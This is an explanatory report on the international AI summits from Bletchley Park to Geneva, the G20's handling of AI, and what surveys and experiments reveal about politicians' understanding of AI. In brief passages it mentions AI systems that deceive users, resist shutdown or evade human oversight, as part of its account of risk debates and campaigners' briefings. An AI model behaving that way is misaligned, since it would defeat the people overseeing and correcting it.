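# Political leaders' understanding of AI and the international AI summits since 2023

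## The AI summits since 2023 and the expert bodies beside them

Governments have held four international summits on artificial intelligence (AI) since November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. A fifth is due in Geneva in June 2027. Presidents, prime ministers and ministers attend, along with researchers, campaigners and the heads of AI companies. At each summit, governments have endorsed a declaration of their intentions, which has no legal force. The G20, an older forum of large economies, has also discussed AI at its own leaders' meetings.

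Over the same three years, governments have also built up standing expert bodies for AI. These bodies have permanent staff or appointed experts and a lasting mandate to assess, test, monitor or advise, so their work continues between summits. Some test AI models, and others assess published research. A summit can get a president to spend a day on AI, which a team of specialists rarely can. It is less clear how much of the specialists' work a summit can do.

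### What the governments are worried about

Much of the concern is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about chemistry, while many older systems did a single job, such as reading X-rays. As the technology improves, the label passes to newer models, so those at the frontier when ministers met at Bletchley Park are no longer there. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a University of Oxford policy memo, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "advanced AI", which they also apply to specialised systems as powerful as the best of the day. They argue for a separate series of summits because, in their view, no other forum is dedicated to the most capable systems, although the G7, the G20 and the United Nations all discuss AI.

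The risks that governments have discussed fall roughly into three groups. One is misuse, in which a person uses a model to help do deliberate harm, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. Even without secret information, a model's patient, competent help may be enough for someone who could never have hired an expert.

Loss of control over an AI system can happen without anyone intending harm. A system that acts on its own over many steps may pursue a goal in ways its operators did not foresee, and they may then be unable to stop or correct it. Researchers disagree sharply about how likely this is.

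Harms to work and society, such as lost jobs, convincing fake recordings and unfair decisions by software about loans or benefits, come mostly from ordinary use of AI and are spread over many people. Concentration of power is another of these harms. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's computing infrastructure for AI, and that many people at the summit were nervous about this.

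Who should attend a summit depends largely on which of these risks it covers. Only a few companies and countries build frontier models, so a meeting about the models' most dangerous abilities can be small, even though people everywhere are at risk. Jobs and fake recordings concern nearly every government. Velasco and colleagues warn that a summit on every AI topic would draw in many more technology companies and tangle the talks in older disputes, such as those over social media.

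### How a summit is prepared

A government offers to host an AI summit and the others accept, with no fixed rule for the choice. Switzerland declared its interest in June 2025, in the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), and left the final decision to the New Delhi summit the following February. Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028* reported that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced Geneva as the host at the leaders' plenary there, and that the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, confirmed it.

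The host then sets the theme and the agenda. The Swiss cabinet did this for the Geneva summit in August 2026. It put one ministry in charge of the preparations and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the CERN physics laboratory, to coordinate them. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs.

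The host also decides whom to invite, so an expert institution that attends by invitation cannot count on being heard every year. The United States, which hosts the G20 leaders near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, has not invited South Africa, although South Africa is a member. It has also not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, according to The National's *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (2026). Britain takes over the G20 in 2027 and has privately indicated that it will invite both institutions back, according to Reuters's *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026).

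Officials do most of the bargaining. Each leader has a sherpa, a personal representative who prepares the summit. According to *The G20*, a guide from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), the sherpas oversee the G20's negotiations throughout the year. In October 2026, two months before leaders were due to take up the Miami declaration, the African Union's sherpa went to Washington to discuss its early version, the "zero draft", with her American counterpart, by the African Union's account in Mereja's *AU G20 seat* (2026).

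Ministers may settle some of these questions even earlier. In September 2026, G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, agreed to *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which G20 leaders are to consider formally adopting in December. In the principles, the ministers urged governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). This wording would not rule out a government institute that tests models but has no legal powers over companies, because such an institute is not a regulator. It does suggest that the United States, this year's host, wants light-touch regulation of AI.

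Much of the text is usually ready for leaders to endorse by the time they arrive, although negotiations sometimes overrun. In New Delhi in 2026, delegates expected the declaration on the Friday, but it came out late on the Saturday, as Nolan noted. Even so, a leader's endorsement is poor evidence of what the leader knows about AI, because a knowledgeable sherpa could negotiate the same declaration for a president who knows very little.

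The AI summits have no secretariat, meaning no office with its own staff to keep records and follow up after each summit. The G20 has none either, and relies instead on a "troika" in which the past, present and next hosts work together. AI summit hosts have cooperated more loosely. Britain helped South Korea run the Seoul summit, and the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028, is to be a partner for the Geneva summit.

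Velasco and colleagues see both benefits and drawbacks in this arrangement. A government that can shape the event will put its own prestige behind it, and the light format won the series early political support. The drawbacks are patchy record-keeping, knowledge lost when the organisers change, and a focus that follows the host's national priorities. Their memo proposes a small semi-permanent team that would stay on from one summit to the next. It offers advice and does not claim to be academic research. Its conclusion that the early summits succeeded deserves some caution, because its co-authors include staff of the AI company Google DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the expert report that the first summit commissioned. The memo is more reliable on how the summits are run, since organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind it.

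### From New Delhi to Geneva

The G20 began in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. National leaders have met as the G20 since the 2008 financial crisis. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. According to the G20, they account for around 85% of the world's economic output and about two-thirds of its population. The presidency passes to another country each year.

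AI has been a small part of the G20's work. In 2019 the members adopted the G20 AI Principles, a short non-binding text drawn from principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. When the leaders met in New Delhi on 9 and 10 September 2023, they reaffirmed those principles in one passage of a declaration that also dealt with debt, taxation and research on millet. They also promised in that passage a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation and further discussion of international governance (G20, 2023). Three years later ministers were still citing the 2019 principles in the AI Prosperity Objectives (G20, 2026), but repeated citation is not evidence that any government has changed course because of them.

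Less than two months after the New Delhi meeting, Britain started a separate process by hosting the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Velasco and colleagues list 27 invited countries and the European Union; counting Britain gives the 28 countries and the EU cited in many accounts. All of them attended a first day for ministers and signed the Bletchley Declaration. A smaller group of leaders met on the second day and agreed a further statement on safety testing. Britain invited China only to the ministerial meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS.

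The AI summits and the G20 are easy to confuse because many of the same governments take part in both, but neither forum reports to the other. Fifteen of the G20's 19 countries were at Bletchley Park. Argentina, Mexico, Russia, South Africa and the African Union were not on the British list of participants. Kenya, Rwanda, Singapore and Switzerland were on the list, although they do not belong to the G20.

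South Korea and Britain held the second AI summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The same governments took part as in the first, but the event was smaller, with a leaders' session by video link and a meeting of ministers in Seoul the next day. President Yoon Suk Yeol added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. Some critics thought this would dilute what had made the first summit distinctive, and CSIS partly agreed. At the summit, companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, made a set of voluntary promises on severe risks called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

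France broadened the summits further. It called the third one the AI Action Summit, and French officials told CSIS well in advance that safety would be one of five topics. Organisers expected more than 90 countries to attend, about three times as many as at Bletchley Park.

India's AI Impact Summit followed in February 2026, the first in the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Swissinfo (2026) reported that Brazil's President Lula was among the leaders who attended. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, including the United States and China. Commerce took up much of the week. India's electronics minister spoke of more than $200 billion in expected investment, and Nolan found that the summit often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group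 on AI risk, told her that delegates in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control over AI more urgently than ever, but that none of this reached the official outcome.

| Meeting | Dates | Host | Process | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 leaders, New Delhi | 9–10 September 2023 | India | G20 | G20 leaders |
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI summit series | Ministers from 28 countries and the EU; a smaller group of leaders on day two |
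| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | AI summit series | The same governments; leaders by video, ministers in person |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | February 2025 | France | AI summit series | More than 90 countries expected beforehand |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | India | AI summit series | Leaders, ministers and company heads; 88 endorsements |
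| G20 leaders, near Miami | 14–15 December 2026 | United States | G20 | 34 countries expected, South Africa not invited |
| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | AI summit series | Planned |
| Next AI summit | 2028 | United Arab Emirates | AI summit series | Planned |

The summits have grown larger and less frequent. The participants at Bletchley Park meant to meet every six months, but they kept to that schedule only once. The Paris summit came almost nine months after the one before it, and New Delhi came a year after Paris. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, gives a date for the Geneva summit that is 16 months after New Delhi.

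### The standing bodies, and five jobs

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit. These government bodies test advanced models and study their risks. By early 2025, nine countries and the EU had linked their institutes or similar offices in a network. The EU's member is the European AI Office, which it set up under its AI Act. For the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, appointed experts assess the published research for governments without prescribing policy. The UN General Assembly appoints the 40 experts on the UN's own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The OECD has its own permanent staff and hosts the Global Partnership on AI, an older initiative of France and Canada.

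The UN also began a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. It is a political meeting, separate from the summit that the city will host in 2027.

The summits helped create some of these expert bodies, which complicates any comparison between them. If a summit prompts a government to open an institute, the summit deserves some credit for what the institute's staff later find, even though the staff did the research. It helps to compare the summits and the expert bodies on particular jobs, and at least five need doing if governments are to deal with AI risk together.

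Summits help get leaders' attention because leaders have to be briefed by a fixed date. AI competes with wars and budgets for their time, yet only a head of government can settle a quarrel between ministries or find large sums at short notice. Velasco and colleagues add that the presence of heads of state pushed companies to give safety a higher priority and strengthened their safety teams. This is plausible, but it is testimony from people close to the events, and they offer no measurement.

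Assessing the science takes longer. Experts have to go through a large and fast-growing body of research to establish what is known, what is disputed and what nobody has studied yet, and then explain it in terms a minister can use. They need months to do this, and they need to return to it as the models change.

Testing a model requires access to it, preferably before its public release, and staff who understand the danger being tested for. To find out whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, a government needs people who know how pathogens are made. It also needs the company's cooperation or a law that compels it.

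Someone also has to keep a list of what governments and companies promised, check after a year or two whether they kept those promises, and publish the result even when it embarrasses the next host. In the Oxford memo, this is one of the tasks a secretariat would take on.

The last job is responding to incidents. When an AI system does serious damage, or does something its developer had forbidden, officials in several countries may need to speak to each other within hours, so they need to know beforehand whom to call. The summits are too infrequent for this. After an accident in the week following the New Delhi summit, governments would have waited 16 months for the next one. In September 2026, the United States and China discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. In mid-November it was still not operational, and the two governments relied largely on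 direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Washington's new name for AI.

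## What surveys and experiments show about politicians' knowledge of AI

A politician can understand AI in at least three ways. The first is knowing how the technology works, for example that engineers train a language model on huge amounts of text instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. The second is knowing what AI may do to jobs, elections or national security, which requires little engineering knowledge. The third is knowing whose advice to trust when a company and a university make opposite claims about the same product.

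A person can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. A former programmer may be naive about lobbyists, and a finance minister who could not describe a neural network may still be a good judge of how AI affects tax revenue. For a president or prime minister, knowing whom to trust probably matters most, because nobody in that job has time to master AI, vaccines or interest rates.

Most researchers have asked politicians about AI's effects on society and relied on them to rate their own knowledge. The politicians in these studies are mostly members of parliament, state legislators and local officials. None of the studies gives separate results for ministers or heads of government, the politicians who attend the summits.

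### How politicians rate themselves

Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that only 23% of the 108 British members of parliament surveyed felt that they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. The polling company YouGov conducted the survey between 3 and 31 May, about six months before the Bletchley Park summit. Appraise is a network for people who work in AI policy and advocacy.

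That is about 25 people. If YouGov's sample was as good as a random one, the share in the whole House of Commons was between 15% and 30%. The question was about AI's effects, so it didn't test whether MPs knew how a model works. It also measured confidence more than knowledge. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, a well-read MP could honestly have answered that nobody understood the implications yet, while a badly informed one could have answered yes.

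Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* reports a survey in which 45% of MPs thought AI was developing too fast and 22% disagreed. Safety was the priority for introducing AI for 60%, while 14% chose innovation and growth. Only 6% believed that existing regulators had the skills to govern AI, and 69% lacked confidence in them, although the government had recently given those regulators the job. Labour and Conservative MPs were almost equally doubtful.

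These answers are dated, because the general election of July 2024 replaced about half of the House and the technology has changed a great deal. A new figure would not be hard to get, since Savanta (2025), another polling company, surveyed 107 MPs in five weeks for a publishers' trade body.

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from US counties, towns and townships in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. Just over half said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their current job, and 30% said they would.

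This is still a self-rating, but it concerns a decision the official might have to take. However, 57% of the officials thought it unlikely that their local government would have to decide anything about AI in the next few years. A busy county commissioner who believes that has good reason not to spend time reading about AI. The officials were least sure about international questions. About a quarter answered "don't know" when Hatz and colleagues asked how AI would affect international conflict or the chance of a war between great powers.

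Zambia's National Assembly surveyed all its members and staff before designing a training course. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), a world body of national parliaments, reports in *Transforming Parliaments webinar series* (2026) that 59% of respondents indicated an understanding of ethical considerations and 47% of privacy concerns. The organisers also found widespread misconceptions about AI, and 92% of respondents wanted continuous training. The 59% is not comparable with the British 23%, because the questions differed and the Zambian results combine members with their staff.

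At the same IPU event, a participant from the Norwegian parliament raised the problem of political advisers who may know far more about AI than the members they serve. A politician who knows little about AI can still make sound decisions with a good adviser, provided they can tell a good adviser from a bad one. Self-ratings of knowledge don't measure how good a politician's advisers are or how well the politician can judge them.

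*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the public, tested knowledge of AI with three factual questions. The correct answers were face recognition, the AI company Anthropic, and deepfakes, which are convincing fake images or recordings. The survey counted people as having high knowledge only if they answered all three correctly. This is a crude test, since someone can know a company's name without knowing how its models work. Few ministers would want to take a similar quiz, but it would be better than asking them how well informed they feel, because it could reveal mistakes.

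Politicians' use of AI is little evidence that they understand it. *Calls for greater transparency*, from Edinburgh Napier University, reports an analysis suggesting that members of the Swedish parliament used AI to help produce nearly 10% of their motions in the 2025–2026 session. Peter Barclay, a computer scientist at the university, warned that AI can shift the tone of a document or introduce errors. The texts often read so well that even the person who signs one may miss these problems.

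### What campaigners found in private meetings

Some of the most direct evidence about politicians' technical knowledge comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, for the foreseeable future. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, describes 140 introductory briefings of British parliamentarians and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. She writes that the parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to do so.

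This gap is serious because a minister who thinks of a model as ordinary software will assume that the company can find the faulty line and delete it, and will not see why an institute is needed to test the model. However, García Martínez does not say how many of her listeners were surprised, and a group that briefs lawmakers has some reason to present them as needing briefings. She attributes part of the problem to workload, since a British parliamentarian often has two to five staff to cover everything from bus services to national legislation.

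By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had endorsed the campaign's statement, which cites warnings that AI could cause human extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. By July, more than 125 lawmakers were backing the campaign, according to Fortune (2026). García Martínez treats a public endorsement as a sign that the politician understands the issue.

Her own account gives reasons to doubt this. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had joined, supporters introduced their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to sign when people they trusted had already done so. An MP who signs on a colleague's word may have learned very little about AI. There was also no comparison group, and politicians who accept a meeting about superintelligence are probably more curious about it than those who decline.

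The meetings seem to have mattered more than letters from the public. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that more than 10,000 emails from the group's British subscribers directly brought in only five to ten supporters. This is some evidence that a conversation can win a politician's support, but nobody tested what the politicians knew before or after the meetings.

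### An experiment with 7,300 legislative offices

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy in late 2021. They randomly assigned each office to one of six versions of the email (Schiff and Schiff, 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*).

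Each email combined one of three kinds of content with one of two framings of AI. Some offices received expert information, with a fact sheet. Others received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police arrested by mistake because of facial recognition software. The control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Within each group, some emails stressed economic and technological competition and others stressed ethics. Every email also invited the office to an online seminar for legislators that December.

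Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked on the links, who registered for the seminar and who attended. Compared with the control group, engagement was 28% higher among offices that received expert information and 34% higher among those that received a story. They concluded only that stories worked as well as expert information. The ethical framing worked as well as the economic one.

Both percentages are relative to engagement in the control group, so their practical size depends on how many control offices engaged. A 28% increase would raise engagement from 20 in 100 offices to about 26, or from 2 in 100 to fewer than 3. The lower starting rate is the more realistic of the two, because politicians' offices receive so many emails.

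Because the offices received their versions at random, Schiff and Schiff can attribute the difference to the emails. They also recorded behavior, which is better evidence than self-reports. But a click doesn't show comprehension. Someone can open a fact sheet and close it after two lines. The person who opened it may have been an assistant who never mentioned it to the legislator, and a legislator can sit through a seminar and come away with the wrong idea. The experiment measured attention, which is necessary for any of the three kinds of understanding but doesn't guarantee them.

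In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Schiff and Schiff go further, calling the stories "persuasive" and suggesting that they help legislators "get up to speed quickly". To support either claim, they would have needed to ask the legislators about their beliefs or test their knowledge before and after the emails.

They also found that legislatures with full-time staff and more resources engaged much more than those that meet for only a few weeks a year. The least informed legislatures are therefore among the hardest to reach. The same may be true of countries. A large government can send specialists to prepare its leader for an AI summit, while a small one may have a single official who also covers telecoms and postal services.

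Like the emails, summits get politicians to attend. Attendance lists confirm this for summits but don't measure what attendees learned, and no summit host has published a before-and-after test of its guests' knowledge.

### Shared worries, different remedies

The same two researchers also invited the legislators to take a survey, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2%. Staff could reply on a legislator's behalf. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports the results. People who answer an optional survey on AI are likely to care about AI more than most, and Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. The survey ran in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT, so the pattern of the answers is now more useful than the levels.

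The questionnaire's only measure of knowledge was how much people said they had heard about AI. It covered AI's effects in much more detail, and Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on them. Given two views to choose from, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose the one that treated AI's social and ethical risks as a major concern. Similar shares of both parties also wanted regulation to start now.

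Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how to regulate AI. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, and most Republicans preferred looser oversight. The parties also disagreed about uses of AI connected to existing partisan disputes. When Jacobson and colleagues asked about police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. For self-driving cars, which were not connected to such a dispute, 28% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought so.

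This survey also provides the best evidence among these studies on whom politicians trust about AI. Legislators ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to each on AI policy. Republicans ranked private companies far higher than Democrats did. Democrats ranked academics and the federal government higher than Republicans did, and international bodies such as the United Nations considerably higher. When asked specifically about AI's ethical and social effects, however, both parties were equally willing to listen to academics, and on average ranked them second.

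Two bills in Colorado fit this pattern. In 2021 the legislature debated a bill on the use of AI in setting insurance prices. Insurers testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics testified for a bill restricting facial recognition, and it won some Republican votes. The academics may have helped, but the second bill also threatened fewer private businesses because it dealt mainly with police and schools.

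State committees' reports on AI give a different impression from the legislators' survey answers. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of those had published at least one report. It coded the reports from all 18 for the benefits and risks they covered. The committees consistently gave more weight to benefits, and their treatment of risks was often brief and vague. They also tended to list risks one by one, whereas researchers stress that a system's harms depend on the people and institutions around it.

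A committee may write little about risks because its members know little about them, because it was instructed to look for economic growth, or because it decided the risks are manageable. The benchmark is also open to question. Migineishvili and colleagues compared the reports with a catalogue of risks drawn from academic research, much of it by people who specialize in studying harm, and acknowledge that neither the policymakers' view nor the researchers' is ideal.

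### What can be read from a leader's speeches

Most of the evidence on how well heads of government understand AI is what they say and do in public. This is weaker evidence than a survey because staff draft leaders' speeches, and leaders want something from the audience.

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) scored 14 texts by AI executives for excessive faith in technology. He warned that his scores were not objective measures of what the executives believed. He also noticed that they often acknowledged a risk as a preamble to proposing more technology. Similarly, a political leader who mentions a danger may be worried about it, or may be using it to introduce an announcement.

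In spring 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, published a policy paper that promised a "pro-innovation approach" to AI. On 8 June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. He may have learned something alarming in between. He may instead have already known the facts and begun to weigh them differently, or seen a chance for Britain to lead on a subject that no other country had claimed. Or he may not have changed his mind at all, because a government can regulate most AI companies lightly and still want to discuss the worst dangers.

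JD Vance, the American vice president, told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Jacobson and colleagues quote the remark as a sign of how American policy had shifted. Vance mentioned that safety had been the title of an earlier conference, so he knew of the subject and chose to set it aside, but this doesn't show how well he understood it. He may have judged the risks to be small, or smaller than the harm from regulation. The United States also had the most to lose from rules on AI, since American private investment in the technology reached $100 billion in 2024, according to Migineishvili and colleagues.

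President Trump's record suggests the same thing over a longer period. His administration began dismantling his predecessor's AI policies, which it called barriers to innovation, and proposed a ten-year halt to state AI regulation, which Congress rejected. In September 2026 the United States hosted the G20 ministers who urged governments not to create new AI regulators. This consistency looks more like a settled judgement or a steady interest than confusion, though people can also hold a mistaken view for years.

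The evidence on Narendra Modi is thinner. At the New Delhi summit, his electronics minister promoted the investment that India expected. A host who hopes to attract investors has reason to sound optimistic, whatever he privately thinks about the risks, so the minister's remarks don't show how much Modi knows about AI.

Each of these cases is compatible with more than one explanation. The explanations do predict different things, which somebody could in principle observe.

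| Explanation of a leader's position | Result of a factual quiz | Effect of a good private briefing | Effect of a change in what the leader stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Wrong answers on points that matter to the decision | The position changes | Little effect |
| A different judgement of the risk | Right answers, including facts that opponents rely on | Little effect unless the briefing contains new evidence | Little effect |
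| An interest | Right or wrong answers | Private views may change, but the public position stays | The public position changes |

In practice the explanations overlap. A leader whose country profits from AI has less reason to ask for bad news about it, so self-interest can lead to ignorance. A self-interested argument can also be correct. In 2019 Idaho's legislature debated software that helps courts decide who should stay in custody before trial. The director of the American Bail Coalition, a trade association of bail insurers, was a leading critic and attacked the secrecy of this "black box technology". Jacobson and colleagues point out that the software threatened his members' income. But he was right that defendants could not see how it worked, and both parties voted unanimously to open it to inspection.

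There are too few heads of government for an experiment, but researchers could run one with ministers' offices or legislators. They could brief a randomly chosen half of the offices first and the rest some months later, giving everyone a short quiz and confidential policy questions before each round of briefings. If the group briefed first did better on the second quiz and also changed its policy answers, ignorance had partly explained its earlier answers. If its knowledge improved but its policy answers stayed the same, those answers more likely came from judgement or self-interest. To distinguish judgement from self-interest, researchers could compare what politicians say in office with what they say after leaving it, when they have less to gain.

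### Whether better-informed leaders would agree more

People who want summits to educate leaders often assume that leaders who knew more about AI would agree more easily. The surveys of American local officials offer some support for this. In 2022, before ChatGPT, 75% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans thought government should regulate AI. In 2023 the shares were 84% and 68%, so the gap between the parties halved from 32 points to 16.

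Better information may not explain this, because Hatz and colleagues did not test whether the officials knew more in 2023. Shared fear could also have led officials to agree, since the share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. The two surveys also reached separate samples of officials, and Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences in that year.

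García Martínez's meetings offer a little more support. She had expected Labour and Conservative politicians to react differently, but found that a background in computer science, or an interest in problems such as climate change, mattered more than party. Politicians from across the spectrum later endorsed a statement supporting binding regulation, but they were the ones who had agreed to meet her, and the statement left out the details that parties usually fight over.

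Those details can break up an agreement. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties passed a law requiring companies to tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews. Two years later, the legislature considered an amendment that would also require some companies to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires, and a small bloc of Republicans voted against it. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that early agreement on AI was partly a "pseudo-consensus", which lasted while the problem stayed vague and the remedies were mild. If they are right, teaching politicians more about AI could make them disagree more, because they would see more clearly whom each rule would burden.

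People who know a lot about AI also disagree about it. Pérez-Urbina studied executives who run or fund AI companies and found that their public positions ranged from almost unlimited faith in technology to serious criticism of it. Their positions moved further apart after the release of ChatGPT. Executives have interests of their own, which makes the comparison less clear, but the independent researchers who study loss of control also disagree sharply.

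Hatz and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans held similar views about most of AI's effects but differed over policy, and the state legislators showed much the same pattern. Better information, whether from a briefing or from a scientific report written for governments, could correct a minister who thinks that engineers program a model's deceptions by hand. It is much less likely to settle how far a government should restrict a profitable industry, or whether to trust a company over a UN panel. Politicians disagree even about whether governments should learn more about AI. Republican legislators were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building government capacity and expertise in the subject.

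## What the summit declarations say about risk

At every summit so far, most of the governments present have endorsed a common text. These declarations are in one respect better evidence than speeches, because dozens of governments have to accept the wording, while a speech commits only the person who gives it.

Six sets of texts cover the period: the AI passage in the G20 leaders' declaration of September 2023, the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the Seoul texts of May 2024, the Paris statement of February 2025, the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, and the Carolina Principles, which G20 ministers endorsed in September 2026.

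None of the summit declarations is legally binding, so diplomats argue about verbs instead of legal duties. Governments make a stronger commitment when they "resolve" to do something than when they "aim" to do it. When they only "take note" of a proposal, they acknowledge it without approving it.

The table compares the texts on five points. Seoul has two rows because leaders and ministers endorsed separate texts there.

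| Text | Catastrophic harm or loss of control | Action with a date | Body created or given a task | Checking | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 New Delhi, 2023 | Neither | None on AI | None on AI | None | G20 leaders |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Both | Only a plan to meet again in 2024 | None, but support for a research network | None | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 |
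| Seoul Declaration and annex, 2024 | Neither | None | Support for AI safety institutes and a network of them | An intention to "report progress" | 10 countries and the EU |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Severe risks, including AI that evades human oversight | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit | Joint work for the safety institutes | None on governments | 27 countries and the EU |
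| Paris statement, 2025 | Neither | None | A public-interest AI platform and observatories on jobs | None | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; not the US or UK |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Neither | None | Voluntary platforms, mostly just "noted" | None | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency |
| Carolina Principles, 2026 | Neither | None | None | None | G20 ministers at Chapel Hill; no list of names |

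Governments did not agree in any of these texts to let an outsider verify what they had done. The leaders in Seoul came closest, writing in an annex that they intended to coordinate their efforts and report progress, but they didn't specify to whom they would report or by when.

### From the G20 text to the Bletchley text

In their 2023 New Delhi declaration, the G20 leaders put AI at the end of a long section on digital technology. They wrote that AI promised prosperity and listed the topics that governments had to address, from human rights to data protection. The list included safety, but only as a single word, and the leaders did not mention severe risks.

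Less than eight weeks later, the governments at Bletchley Park endorsed the same list in the same order, changing "biases" to "bias mitigation" and little else. They also kept the G20 formula of a "pro-innovation" approach that maximises benefits and takes risks into account. Diplomats often reuse wording that their governments have already accepted so that they don't have to argue about it again. The list is therefore poor evidence of what ministers learned or decided at Bletchley Park.

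The passage on frontier AI was new. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They said this harm could come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment here means the match between what a system pursues and what people want from it. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they added that the dangers were hard to predict because nobody fully understood what the models could do.

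The sentence doesn't show how likely the signatories thought a catastrophe was, because they gave no probability and didn't define "catastrophic". An official could have accepted it whether they put the chance of disaster at one in a million or one in five. "Issues of control" is also milder than "loss of control". Even so, 15 of the G20's 19 countries accepted this wording less than two months after endorsing a G20 text that had nothing like it. They included the United States, China, India and Brazil, which agree on few security questions.

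The commitments in the Bletchley Declaration were more cautious than its description of the risks. The governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, with better testing tools, more expertise in government and more openness from companies. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in the short text, once in the promise to "as appropriate act" on frontier risks. The only date in the declaration is the year of the next meeting.

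The signatories created no institution. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute by itself, as ministers told the UK Parliament, and could have done so without the other 27 countries, though the summit gave Britain an audience and a reason to act quickly.

The G20 leaders were more specific about crypto-assets in the same 2023 declaration. They endorsed recommendations from the Financial Stability Board, a standing body that monitors risks in the world's financial system. They also asked the Board to promote those recommendations and arranged for finance ministers to discuss the next steps that October. They could do this partly because the Board had already done the technical work and had staff to continue it. No equivalent body for AI existed in September 2023. One comparison can't prove that this explains the difference, since crypto-assets had also caused large, recent losses, but it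 does show that G20 texts don't have to be vague.

### More detail and fewer names in Seoul

Leaders and ministers endorsed three texts in Seoul, all of which appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders' declaration, the broadest of the three, treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals and referred to risks only in general terms. In its annex on AI safety institutes, the Seoul Statement of Intent, the leaders wrote that they wanted an international network and that cooperation might include sharing information about models and monitoring harms and incidents.

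China did not endorse the leaders' declaration at Seoul, where the leaders' session reconvened a group that had already met without China at Bletchley Park. The ten countries that endorsed the declaration, along with the EU, were the same ones whose leaders had backed a statement on testing on the second day at Bletchley, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Britain had not invited China to that day's session.

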